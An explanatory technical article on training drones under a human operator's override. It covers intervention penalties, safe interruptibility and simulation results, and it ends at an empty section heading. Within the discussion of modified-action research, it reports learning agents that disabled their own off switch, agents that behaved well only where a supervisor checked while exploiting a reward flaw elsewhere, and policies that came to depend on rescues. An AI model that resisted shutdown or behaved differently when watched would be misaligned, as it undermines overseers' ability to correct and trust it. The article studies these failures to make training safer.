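# Training a Drone in Flight Under a Human Operator's Override: Safety, Testing and Audit

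## How a person supervises a drone while it learns

A small drone can learn to steer itself by practising in the air while a person, called the operator, stands by with a remote controller, ready to take over. Engineers work this way when they want a drone that can handle real branches, gusts and noisy sensors but cannot accept the crashes that unsupervised practice would cause. Training changes the drone's policy, the function that turns sensor readings into flight commands.

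*Vision-based Navigation of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Orchards* (Wei, Ragbir and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical training flight in an orchard near Davis, California. A 1.8 kg quadcopter (a drone with four rotors) flew down the rows between fruit and nut trees at about head height and 0.6 metres per second. Thirty times a second, the policy takes in the front camera's picture and the drone's attitude and velocity, and outputs a single number for how fast to turn left or right. A conventional autopilot holds the height and forward speed. The operator watches and, when the drone keeps heading for a branch, takes control through the transmitter (on some drones by flipping a switch), turns the drone away, flies it somewhere safe and gives control back to the policy. The operator, rather than an instrument, judges what is safe. After each round of flights, the researchers add the stretches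 that the operator flew to the training data, leave out those that the policy flew, retrain the policy and fly again.

An override is the period in which the operator's commands replace the policy's. Researchers also call it an intervention or a takeover. It ends with the handback, when control returns to the policy. The handback has its own term because the policy may not resume where it left off. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studies drone policies that carry a running memory of the flight. During an override, that memory keeps recording the effects of the operator's steering.

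Designers must also decide how much the operator may override. When Wei and colleagues gave their pilot full control of the drone, the training results were inconsistent, because a pilot might climb above the trees or fly very slowly. So they let the pilot correct only the turning command while collecting training data, though the pilot could still take control in an emergency.

### Reward, imitation and learning in flight

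In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and adjusts the policy so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. A person has to write the rule that sets the reward. In the simulator that Conrad and colleagues use, the drone gains points for progress towards its destination and a bonus for arriving. It loses points for passing too close to other aircraft, for jerky turning and for every time step, and it receives a further penalty for a collision.

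Imitation learning needs no such rule. Researchers record what a person did in each situation and train the policy to do the same. The orchard drone learns this way, with training that reduces the squared difference between the turn the policy commands and the turn the pilot commanded in the same spot.

Imitation learning can use the operator's override commands as new examples to copy, and reinforcement learning can treat an override as the crash it averted. In the experiments of *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017), a pilot intervened whenever a real quadrotor was about to crash, and the algorithm treated each intervention as a collision. This convention is simple and sensible, but the data then record the pilot's opinion that a crash was coming rather than an actual crash.

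Online learning means updating the policy from data gathered while that same policy is flying the robot. The updates may come between rounds of flights, as in the orchard, or during the flight. In *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018) updated a simulated quadrotor's policy during flight, whenever new samples from the human arrived. They argue that if updates come late, the operator has to keep correcting the same mistake for much longer before seeing any effect. Updating during flight also means that the policy that receives control at handback may differ slightly from the one that lost it a few seconds before.

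### Demonstrating, intervening and labelling afterwards

A person can teach a flying policy by demonstrating, by intervening or by labelling a flight afterwards. An important difference between these methods is who is flying when the person gives the lesson.

In a demonstration, the human flies the whole episode and the policy learns by copying. Most projects start with demonstrations because an untrained policy can't do anything useful in the air. But good pilots record few difficult maneuvers. In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) taught a drone to dodge trees in a forest. They noted that pilots steer around trees early, so most of the recorded flight is straight, with trees off to the side. A policy that has copied this imperfectly will eventually point the drone at a tree from closer than the pilot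 ever came, and will need a hard turn that the recordings don't contain.

Intervention addresses this by collecting human corrections in the situations where the policy goes wrong. The policy flies, and the human takes over only for the part of the episode that needs correcting. These corrections are shorter than demonstrations, so Goecks and colleagues expect intervention to need less human data for the same number of flights.

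In after-the-fact labelling, the policy flies the drone while the pilot indicates what the right command would have been at each moment. Ross and colleagues did this with a real drone flying among trees, using DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm that collects such labels over several rounds and retrains the policy on all of them together. The system recorded the pilot's joystick commands, but the drone did not carry them out. The pilot found this awkward and, without any response from the drone, tended to command turns that were too hard. The researchers drew a line on the video to show roughly where each command would have sent the drone. They also let the pilot label the flight offline, on a replay at a third of the real speed, because the drone turned too suddenly for anyone to label its turns properly as they happened. The pilot could still take over during a flight or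 force an emergency landing.

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues for having people intervene rather than label. Kelly and colleagues say that people steer by feeling how the vehicle responds, and that their labels are worse without that feedback. Some versions of DAgger do send the human's commands to the vehicle, but a weighted random choice at every time step selects either the human's command or the policy's, which the person at the controls experiences as lag. In HG-DAgger, which Kelly and colleagues tested on a car, the human takes control when it seems necessary and keeps it without interruption until manually handing it back.

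The argument is sound as far as label quality goes, but the method depends on the human noticing danger in time. Kelly and colleagues concede in a footnote that it does not suit settings where the human cannot quickly spot and react to danger. A labeller who works from a slowed-down replay does not need to react quickly, and also covers the whole flight, whereas an intervening operator leaves most of it without comment. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026), a robotics paper about learning from stretches with and without intervention, attaches a 0 or a 1 to every time step, and wherever the value is 0, the entry for the human's action is empty. An empty entry may mean that the operator approved or that the operator was a moment late.

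Either a person or an automatic system can decide when to override the policy. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes human-gated takeover, in which the person decides when to step in, from robot-gated schemes, in which the robot requests help when its situation looks unfamiliar or risky. In runtime assurance, an automatic monitor replaces the policy's command with a trusted controller's when the drone is about to cross a safety limit. *BlenDAgger* (2026) describes a method that blends the human's action with the policy's. The flights most relevant here are plain human-gated ones, with one operator and one switch.

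### Why flight is a hard case

When someone cuts the power to a wheeled robot, it rolls to a halt and stays there. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls such machines fail-passive, meaning that they are safe with the power off. It contrasts them with humanoid robots, which fall over without power, so their safe state is a balanced stance that the controller must maintain continuously. The same reasoning applies to a drone in flight, which would fall from a greater height.

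The closest a drone in flight can come to stopping is hovering, which still requires working motors, working attitude control and a tolerable estimate of the drone's position. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the guide to the safety settings of a widely used open-source autopilot, describes a "Hold" action that makes a multicopter hover and makes a fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot hover, fly in circles. "Disarm" stops the motors immediately, so a multicopter disarmed in mid-air falls.

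A drone also needs room to slow to a hover. In PX4, a multicopter's nominal stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a is the braking acceleration. A drone that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, and 40 metres from 20 metres per second. The formula covers only the braking, not the distance flown while the operator sees the problem and reaches for the switch. At 10 metres per second, the drone travels another 5 metres for every half second that takes.

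Cutting the motors is sometimes the right response. In *Low Level Control of a Quadrotor with Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a very small quadrotor learned to fly on the real hardware. To limit damage, an emergency command stopped its motors when it tilted past 40 degrees or drifted into something. For a tiny drone close to the floor, a short drop is better than hitting something with the motors running. Cutting the motors is a worse option when the drone is heavier, flies higher or has people underneath it.

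In *PAKT* (2026), the operator of a robot arm holds down a button to pause the policy and guides the arm by hand or with an input device. The arm can stay still while the operator thinks. A drone's operator has no such pause and must fly the aircraft properly from the first moment of the override, at whatever attitude and speed the policy has left it.

All this matters more because learning usually takes a great many attempts. Teaching a quadrotor merely to stabilise itself by direct control of its motor speeds requires millions of interactions with the training environment, according to *Curriculum-based Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Robust Stabilization of a Quadrotor* (2025). At the orchard drone's thirty commands a second, one million interactions would take a little over nine hours in the air, or 43 of its 13-minute batteries. Some tasks require fewer, and a drone whose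 autopilot already keeps it level has much less to learn. Learning to avoid obstacles can involve many crashes, however, since the simplest way to learn from a collision is to have one. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation*, mention thousands of collisions, though as a general remark and not a measurement. The figure is plausible, given that Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017), in *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, built a drone solely to fly into things and crashed it 11,500 times to collect data. They remark that most research avoids gathering real flight data on a large scale because of the fear of crashes.

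Researchers either train the drone in a simulator, which never matches the real world exactly, or give a person a switch to override the policy before the drone hits a tree.

### Two tests and a rate

Once a person can override the policy, "how well does it fly?" has two meanings. The notation for telling them apart is simple. Number the time steps of a flight t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let g_t be 1 if the operator is in control at step t and 0 if the policy is. The command that reaches the aircraft is then

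executed command = g_t × (operator's command) + (1 − g_t) × (policy's command).

Since g_t is always 0 or 1, the drone follows only one of the two commands at each step. The mixed policy is the resulting behaviour over a whole flight, with some commands coming from the learned function and others from the operator.

The two tests, which come from Wang and colleagues' study at Baidu and City University of Hong Kong, correspond to the two meanings. The normal test removes the operator's override and evaluates the policy flying by itself. The intervention-aided test leaves the override in place, so it evaluates the mixed policy. Its usual yardstick is the intervention rate, the share of time steps in which the operator is in control:

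IR = (sum of g_t) / (number of steps).

If the operator controls the drone for 30 steps of a 600-step flight, the intervention rate is 30/600, or 5%. At ten steps a second, the flight lasts one minute and the operator flies for three seconds.

Those three seconds could be a single rescue from a head-on collision or ten unnecessary nudges of 0.3 seconds each. The rate is the same in both cases because it measures time, not danger. It also depends on the operator as much as on the policy. With the same policy, a jumpy operator raises the rate and a relaxed one lowers it, but the relaxed one may let the drone crash. Researchers sometimes report other figures. Wei and colleagues, for example, also give the average distance that the drone covers before the pilot has to step in. That figure counts interventions rather than seconds, but it still depends on when the pilot chooses to intervene.

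Training is normally meant to produce a drone that can fly without an operator ready to override it. The normal test measures this directly, but it removes the override that made practice on a real aircraft acceptable, so Wang and colleagues ran it only in simulation. A team that runs only intervention-aided tests can't tell whether the policy would have recovered or crashed if the operator hadn't taken over.

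## Theory: what an override does to the learner

An override changes the training data as well as the flight. The drone goes where the operator steers it and receives the reward there, so the learning algorithm needs a rule for how much of the behavior and reward to credit to the policy. That rule affects whether the policy can later fly without the operator.

### Deriving the 2018 algorithm

Wang and colleagues call their algorithm Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning. They describe the operator with two functions. G(s) is the probability that the operator is in control when the drone is in state s (its speed, attitude, surroundings and so on). π_ref(a|s) is the probability that the operator, once in control, gives command a. The algorithm has access to neither function, only to the switch g_t, which is 1 with probability G(s_t) and 0 otherwise.

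Write π_θ(a|s) for the probability that the policy gives command a, where θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside its neural network. The mixed policy, which actually flies the drone, is then

π_mix(a|s) = G(s) × π_ref(a|s) + (1 − G(s)) × π_θ(a|s).

The next step is to change the reward. The operator prevents the crashes, so the learner can't learn from them, and the algorithm instead charges a fixed penalty b for every step that the operator flies:

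r_mix = r_t − g_t × b.

In the simulator, the ordinary reward r_t was 5 + 20v_d − 50v², with a floor of zero, where v is the drone's speed and v_d is its speed towards the goal. A hovering drone earns 5 per step, and one moving straight towards the goal at 0.2 metres per second earns the maximum of 7. Wang and colleagues set b to 5, so a step that the operator flies straight towards the goal at that speed still earns 2.

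The algorithm then adjusts θ by a policy gradient. For each step it computes a score, Ψ_t, for how much better things went afterwards than a running estimate had predicted. It makes commands with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, by moving θ in the direction

Ψ_t × ∂log π_θ(a_t|s_t)/∂θ.

This is valid only if π_θ produced the flight. Here the mixed policy produced it, so π_mix has to take the place of π_θ in the formula. Only the second term of π_mix contains θ, and differentiating gives

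∂log π_mix/∂θ = K × ∂log π_θ/∂θ, where K = (1 − G(s)) × π_θ(a|s) / π_mix(a|s).

K lies between 0 and 1 and works as a mask on the update. In states where the operator always flies, G is 1 and K is 0. The policy had no influence on the command there, so changing θ would not have changed what happened. K is 1 where the operator never flies, and the update is then the ordinary one.

The algorithm can't compute K because G and π_ref are unknown. Wang and colleagues replace K with (1 − g_t), which keeps the steps that the policy flew and drops those that the operator flew. They warn that the error may be large when G is far from both 0 and 1, though they found it acceptable in their experiments.

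The approximation is better than that warning suggests. If the operator reacts to the state alone, it is right on average and only adds noise. By Bayes' rule, K is the probability that the executed command came from the policy, given the state and the command. Suppose that in some state the operator overrides the policy half the time, and the drone makes a turn that the operator would choose with probability 0.8 and the policy with probability 0.2. Then K is (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 0.2. On any one such step (1 − g_t) is either 0 or 1, but over many of them it averages 0.2, the same as K.

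Learning goes wrong when the override depends on the command that the policy is about to give. The policy's worst commands are then the ones overridden, and the algorithm discards them because it records the operator's command instead. A human operator usually notices a bad command only after the drone has started to move, when the command's effect is already part of the state, so the error is probably modest. A runtime assurance monitor, however, inspects each command before the drone executes it, so its overrides can depend directly on that command.

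The penalties for overridden steps still affect learning after those steps are dropped, because the score of each earlier step includes later rewards, multiplied by 0.96 for each step of delay. A penalty of 5 therefore lowers the score by about 3.3 for the step ten steps earlier and by about 0.65 for the step fifty steps earlier. This is how the policy learns to avoid situations that lead to an override.

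The mask leaves a gap, though. In states where the operator nearly always flies, the policy receives almost no training, and a larger b doesn't help because the penalty acts only on earlier steps. These tend to be the states close to obstacles. If a gust pushes the drone into one of them when no operator is there, the policy's command is whatever its training elsewhere happens to produce. Wang and colleagues therefore add an imitation term, which trains the policy to copy the operator on the overridden steps. The full loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

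L = −E[ Σ(g_t = 0) Ψ_t × log π_θ(a_t|s_t) − α × Σ(g_t = 1) (μ_θ(s_t) − a_ref)² ].

E is the average over flights, μ_θ(s_t) is the command at the centre of the policy's distribution, a_ref is the operator's command, and α, the weight on copying the operator, is 2. The equation in the paper's main text has a plus sign before α, which would train the policy to disagree with the operator. The supplement has the correct minus sign. With the operator removed in simulation, the policy collided in 42% of test flights when trained without the copying term and in none when trained with it.

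### Two routes past a wall

Suppose a drone can take a short route past a wall, which earns 60 points, or a safe route, which earns 50. On the short route, the policy flies the drone at the wall, and the operator has to take over for four steps to steer around it. If each of those steps carries a penalty of b points, the short route is worth 60 − 4b, which equals the safe route's 50 when b is 2.5.

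If b is 2, the short route is worth 52 and the learner takes it. Nothing looks wrong during training, since the drone arrives every time and earns more than it would on the safe route, but when the operator leaves, the drone flies into the wall. If b is 5, the short route is worth only 40, and the learner takes the safe route.

In general, b has to exceed the difference in reward between the routes divided by the number of overridden steps. The threshold therefore depends on how quickly the operator fixes the problem. If the operator needs only one step, the threshold rises from 2.5 to 10, and a b of 5 is no longer enough. This means that a more skilled operator reduces the drone's total penalty for taking the dangerous route. Designers could avoid this by applying a fixed penalty for each takeover, however long it lasts.

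A penalty can also be too large. With the simulator's reward and a b of 5, a drone that flies at the ideal speed earns 7 per step, minus 5 for each step that the operator flies. Once the operator is flying more than 40% of the time, the drone would earn more by hovering, as long as the operator doesn't take over while it hovers.

The imitation term can change the outcome of the example by training the policy to copy the four rescue steps. If the policy copies them well enough, and the operator notices and stops intervening, the short route becomes worth the full 60 and the drone can fly it alone. If the operator keeps taking over out of habit, the penalty still pushes the learner to the safe route.

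Experiments with automatic overrides show that agents can come to depend on the override, and that a penalty during training can partly reduce this dependence. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 simulated agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, and tested them with the override on and off. In one version of a two-dimensional docking task, agents trained with an override but no penalty succeeded 92% of the time with the override and 34% without it. With a penalty, the figures were 73% and 46%. In the three-dimensional task, penalised agents did about equally well either way (89% and 92%).

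The docking penalty was 0.001 per overridden step and the reward for docking was 1, so the penalty for a hundred overridden steps cancelled a tenth of the reward. Given the two routes, the penalty may have been too small, but Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of its size to future work. Among agents trained in the same way, some became dependent and others didn't, depending on the random seed, so a team that trains one policy and finds it independent can't assume that the next will be.

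### Which algorithms ignore overrides

The learner in the two-route example goes wrong because it counts the rescue as part of the short route's reward. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, worked out which algorithms don't do this, though they were worried about a different mistake. In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The robot learns to stay inside, although its owners value the outdoor work more.

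They call a learner safely interruptible if, despite interruptions in training, its policy becomes optimal under the assumption that no one will interrupt it again. Their model of interruption has the same form as the mixed policy above, but with G(s) split into two factors. The first indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption. The second, θ_t (unrelated to the network's θ), is the probability that the robot obeys once someone has pressed the button.

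Q-learning, a standard algorithm, is safely interruptible under their conditions. It keeps a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state, γ is the discount, and the maximum runs over every action a′ available there. The update uses the best action in the table, whoever actually acts next. Sarsa, a close relative, uses the action that was executed next. If the operator chose that action, the operator's behaviour enters the value, and Sarsa learns what a state is worth with interruptions included. Orseau and Armstrong repair it by drawing the next action from the robot's own policy instead.

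The proof requires Q-learning to try every action in every state again and again, including the one that hits the wall, which is hard to accept in flight. If the operator always intervened in time, the learner would never correct its initial guess about the value of flying straight on. So θ_t has to stay below 1 and approach it slowly, which on a drone would mean a takeover switch that sometimes does nothing. The proof also assumes that the robot can get from any state to any other, which isn't true once a drone is wrecked.

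The two approaches also have conflicting purposes. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is already correct and that the interruption has nothing to do with the task, as with the rain, whereas Wang and colleagues treat the interruption as information about danger. Each is right about some overrides. The policy should learn to avoid part of the field when the operator takes over because of a branch there, but not when the reason is an approaching helicopter. A log that contains only g_t doesn't show why the operator took over, so it would make sense to record the reason as well.

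Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalise the problem. The usual model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. Langlois and Everitt add a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a is executed in state s when the policy is π. Wang's mixed policy is one such function. Other such functions describe a damaged motor, or a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before letting it act. Langlois and Everitt then compare the policies that different algorithms settle on. One test was a grid world in which the agent could disable its own off switch.

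| Algorithm | Next action assumed in the update | Response to overrides | Disabled the off switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best in its own table | Ignores them | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | One drawn from its own policy | Ignores them | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one executed | Adapts to future ones, ignores the current one | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | None; compares total rewards of whole policies | Adapts fully | Yes |

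Whether an algorithm ignores overrides depends on the quantity it maximises, and in particular on whether that quantity includes the effect of the override. Earlier researchers had suspected that it depended on whether the algorithm learns on-policy, from the behaviour of the policy it is improving, or off-policy. The table rules that out, since Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and ignores overrides. *Discovering Agents* (2022) notes in a later analysis of the same model that ignoring the override mechanism is generally a mistake for an agent that is only trying to earn the most reward.

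A learner can adapt to overrides by behaving properly only where the supervisor checks. In another of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, a supervisor first ran the agent's policy in a simulation and aborted the real task if the policy exploited a flaw in the reward during the simulation. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies produced a policy that behaved properly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. Q-learning produced a policy that tried to exploit the flaw in both, was caught every time and earned less. Langlois and Everitt argue that the Q-learning policy is preferable because it lets the supervisor see that the reward is wrong.

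Neither paper analyses the 2018 algorithm. It is a policy-search method, and Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. But the algorithm maximises the reward of the mixed policy, measured on flights that include the rescues, which suggests that it belongs with the algorithms that adapt. It should learn to use the operator wherever that increases its reward, unless the penalty is applied, in which case it should learn to avoid the operator.

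It also matters whether the designers log the agent's command or the override's. If they log the agent's, the algorithm treats the override as part of the environment, and even Q-learning will account for it. Hamilton and colleagues tried both. Their penalised version logs the agent's command with the penalty attached, which avoids the problem with Wang's mask. Another version logs the override's command instead.

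All of this theory assumes that the policy responds only to the current state. But the policy in the 2018 study reads the last 25 frames, or 2.5 seconds, so just after a handback its input still includes the operator's flying. Conrad and colleagues extend the modified-action model to such policies by letting the executed action depend on the whole history of the flight.

### Copying the operator, and scoring both commands

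The simplest way to learn from an override is to copy it, as HG-DAgger does. This method uses no reward or penalty, so there is no b to set wrongly, and the policy gains nothing by seeking or avoiding a rescue. In the two-route example, a policy trained this way has no preference between the routes. It learns the four turns at the wall, and the safety of the short route then depends on how accurately it copies them.

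Copying doesn't teach the policy to stay out of trouble. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copies this learns to brake at the last moment instead of slowing down earlier. They instead use the operator's decision to intervene as the only reward: −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step.

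They also derive limits on how far each method can fall short of the best possible policy:

copying: shortfall ≤ (V* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ)

their method: shortfall ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ).

V* is the total reward of the best policy, and V_exp is what the operator's flying would earn. V_ref is what a policy would earn if its flying were as good as the operator's judgement. In the last term, δ is how much worse a command has to look before the operator steps in, and ε is how often the learner's actions differ from those of the operator or the reference policy. Copying is limited by how well the operator flies, while the reward-based method is limited by the better of the operator's flying and judgement. This is useful because people can often see that something is going wrong without being able to correct it well. The result assumes that the operator tends to step in when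 the policy's command is worse.

PVP4Real, from Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, makes use of the rejected command too. On every overridden step it trains a value function Q to give +B to the human's command a_h and −B to the policy's command a_n, by minimising

(Q(s, a_h) − B)² + (Q(s, a_n) + B)², with B = 1.

It spreads these values to other steps through a Q-learning-style update that omits the reward, moving Q(s, a) towards γ × max Q(s′, a′). The policy then learns to choose commands with a high Q, while an extra term trains it to copy the human. In Peng and colleagues' trials, the method trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled one within 15 minutes each.

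Under these formulas, if the operator takes over needlessly and gives the same command the policy would have given, that command gets both targets, +1 and −1, and the value that fits them best is 0. Such an override does little harm, whereas Wang's algorithm applies the full penalty. The formulas also give a good score to the command that took the drone towards the wall. In the state where the operator takes over, the best available command is the operator's, with a value of about +1, and the update passes this value back to the step before. Wang's algorithm and Luo's would both penalise the earlier command. PVP4Real should therefore teach the drone to recover from dangerous situations, but the value rule by itself gives it little incentive to avoid them.

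### What a penalty on overrides teaches

A policy penalised for overrides learns to avoid whatever makes this particular operator act. The penalty reduces the expected number of steps on which the operator takes control, which depends on G(s). Safety depends instead on the probability that the drone would crash from state s if no one intervened. Reducing overrides therefore makes the drone safer only to the extent that the operator's judgement matches the actual danger.

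The evidence suggests that the timing of an override matters a lot. Luo and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker with help from a poor expert, which scored about 20 on a scale where a good policy scores 100. When the expert stepped in at moments that a good value estimate identified as mistakes, the learner reached 103. When the same expert stepped in at random, the learner reached 19. With a strong expert, random timing did little harm (107 against 109), probably because the expert's actions were worth learning from whenever they came. In a separate test, the learned policy got worse as the value estimate became less accurate.

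An operator can override needlessly or fail to override when necessary. Needless overrides do less harm, since they mostly produce detours. Wang and colleagues built their simulated operator from 50,000 frames of people intervening by keyboard, and it sometimes took over when the drone could have avoided the obstacle by itself. A policy trained under this operator will stay further from obstacles than it has to, which wastes time but seldom causes damage.

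Dangers that the operator misses are a worse problem. Suppose a third route earns 65 points and passes close to a thin wire, which the operator can't see from the ground and which the drone clears on calm days. The operator never intervenes, so g_t is 0 throughout. The learner will prefer this route to the other two whatever the value of b, and only a crash that stays in the data could change that. Wang's simulated operator failed to prevent about 5% of collisions, and the experiment excluded those flights so that the policy would learn from overrides alone. That was reasonable for a comparison of algorithms, but a team training a real drone should keep every crash in the data and give it a separate penalty.

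## Simulation experiments: what happens when the operator is removed

A simulated crash damages nothing, so researchers can run the normal test, flying without the operator, as often as they like to measure how much a policy depends on its operator. This dependence varies greatly with the training method. In simulation, researchers have also found a different problem, which arises when the operator is still present and gives control back to the policy.

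### Five training methods, two tests

Wang and colleagues built a field 10 metres square in Gazebo, a robotics simulator, and scattered walls and buckets over it at random. The drone started a metre in front of the field and had to reach a line a metre beyond the far side, flying at a constant height and heading. They generated 100 scenes, used 90 for training and kept 10 for testing.

The simulated operator had two parts. A planner found the shortest clear path on a map of the scene and steered the drone along it. A classifier trained on the keyboard interventions used the drone's tilt, its velocity and the ten nearest obstacles to decide when to take over. Both parts used exact data from the simulator that the policy didn't receive. The training data leave out the roughly 5% of collisions that this operator failed to prevent.

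They then compared five methods, each with up to one million frames of flight (about 28 hours at ten frames a second), and counted collisions in the normal test.

| Method | What the policy learned from | Normal-test flights that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Flights by the simulated operator alone | 40% |
| DAgger | The operator's labels on the policy's own flights | 24% |
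| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Rewards, and its own crashes | 22.5% |
| Intervention aided, no copying | Rewards, and penalties for overrides | 42% |
| Intervention aided, with copying | The same, plus the operator's commands during overrides | 0% |

The policy trained without copying is the important case because its rewards and intervention rate were acceptable in the intervention-aided test, but it crashed in 42% of flights when the operator was removed. The policy trained only on the operator's demonstrations crashed about as often.

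Copying mainly affects what the policy does in the states the mask leaves almost untrained. Since adding copying removed every observed collision, lack of practice near obstacles was probably a bigger problem than any tendency to rely on rescues. The comparison doesn't show how much the penalty contributed, because it doesn't include a method like HG-DAgger, which copies the overrides without penalising them. DAgger's 24% suggests copying alone isn't enough, but DAgger also differs in other ways.

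The percentages come from few flights. Supervised learning was evaluated only once, so its 40% is four crashes in ten flights. The other figures average the last five evaluations on the ten test scenes, which should make 50 flights each. But 22.5% of 50 isn't a whole number, whereas 22.5% of 40 is 9, so the reinforcement learning figure may be missing one evaluation. With no collisions in 50 flights, the true rate behind the 0% figure could still be several percent even if the flights were independent, and these flights repeated the same ten scenes five times. The results also don't show how much the rates vary between training runs. Hamilton and colleagues found that dependence on an override can change with the random seed, so a second run of each method would have been useful.

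A flight without a collision also isn't necessarily successful, since a drone can avoid obstacles by stopping halfway. The course was 12 metres long, and flying it in a straight line at the ideal speed of 0.2 metres per second would take the full 60 seconds allowed. In one test scene, the drone trained by ordinary reinforcement learning stopped in a blind alley from which the DAgger drone and the best intervention-aided drone both found a way out. Plots of the best policy's flights show the drone travelling through the scenes and keeping well clear of obstacles, so it wasn't avoiding collisions merely by hovering.

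The best policy's intervention rate fell below 1%, or less than 0.6 seconds of a one-minute flight, but never reached zero. Wang and colleagues attribute this to needless takeovers by the simulated operator. The people who supplied the keyboard recordings were supervising a half-trained policy, which may have made them quick to step in. The best policy had no collisions in the same scenes when it flew alone, so few of its remaining overrides can have prevented one. Many overrides of the policy trained without copying must have done so, and only the normal test distinguished the two policies.

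### How large the penalty has to be

Hamilton and colleagues did not establish how the size of a penalty affects dependence on an override. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, varied the penalty for a simulated quadrotor with an automatic override, a form of runtime assurance. The override is a safety filter that predicts the next 20 steps of flight, 50 times a second. If the policy's command would break a limit on position, speed or tilt, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that keeps the quadrotor within the limits. The penalty is a weight, α, multiplied by the square of the size of the filter's correction.

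The drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds and earned up to one point per step for staying close to the path, with a maximum of 250. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained five policies for each setting and flew each from 100 starting points.

| Penalty weight α | Average score with the filter | Average score without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
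| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With the filter on, the four settings perform about the same, and a designer would pick a weight of 1. Without the filter, policies trained at that weight can barely follow the path. They score 11.2, which is what a drone would earn by flying the whole course about 1.25 metres off the line. At a weight of 10, the average score holds up without the filter, but the spread rises from 14 points to 50, so some flights still went badly.

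Every version also broke the limits when it flew without the filter, although less often at higher weights. Some of these violations happened because the prescribed path ran slightly outside the permitted area. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that the filter should stay on permanently. That is reasonable for software, which can keep running indefinitely, but it doesn't help a team that wants to fly without its human operator.

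*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) likewise reports that agents are "overly reliant" on a shield (an override that blocks unsafe actions) if it suddenly disappears. The paper proposes applying the shield with a probability that falls over time, so the agent begins to experience the bad outcomes that the shield used to prevent. This suits an overcautious shield, where a breach is unfortunate but not dangerous. On a real drone, it would again mean that the takeover switch sometimes does nothing.

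Agents don't always become dependent on the override, though. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), agents that were penalized for overridden actions broke few if any constraints in training and earned a high return after the override was removed. The method's guarantees allow for worse performance the more often the override would have interrupted the best possible policy, which matters for operators who are quick to intervene.

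### Real people and a simulated landing

Goecks and colleagues had four people use a game controller to teach a simulated quadrotor to land on a small platform on top of a ground vehicle in the simulator AirSim. The policy received 15 numbers, including the drone's position and speed and the platform's position in the downward camera's image, and controlled roll, pitch, yaw and throttle. A landing counted as a success if the drone came down within half a metre of the platform's centre.

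Each participant trained policies from scratch in three ways: with demonstrations alone, with interventions alone, and with demonstrations for the first half of the episodes followed by interventions for the second half. They did this with 4, 8, 12 and 20 episodes. Goecks and colleagues then evaluated the saved policies over 100 landings without the human.

After 20 episodes, the combined method landed successfully 90.25% of the time, with a standard error of 5.63 points, against 76.25% (standard error 2.72) for demonstrations alone. After eight episodes, the figures were 74.75% and 54%. The combined method also used 37.79% less human data at 20 episodes, about 1,570 samples, or two and a half minutes of human flying at 10.5 samples a second.

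Training on interventions alone produced the worst results. A randomly initialized policy behaves erratically, so the operator's corrections are spread across situations that a competent drone would never get into.

The 14-point advantage at 20 episodes is just over twice its standard error if one treats the two groups as independent. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence with only four participants. The same people took part in each condition, so a person-by-person comparison would be more informative. A 90% success rate still means that one landing in ten misses, which is acceptable in AirSim but would be expensive with a real drone.

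This experiment doesn't conflict with the 42% result, because its policy learns only by copying, which Wang and colleagues had to add to get their good result. But Goecks and colleagues didn't report how the trained policies performed with the human still ready to intervene, so their figures show that the policies could land alone but not how much worse they performed without the human.

Testing without the human is also fairer to the human-taught method than to ordinary reinforcement learning, which had 1,000 episodes and a reward only for landing. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed completely when it had to learn all four controls. When the descent rate was constant and it had to learn only roll and pitch, it reached 100% success after about 500 episodes. The human-taught policy's learning speed therefore reflects the difficulty of finding a landing by trial and error as much as the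 quality of the teaching.

### After the operator gives control back

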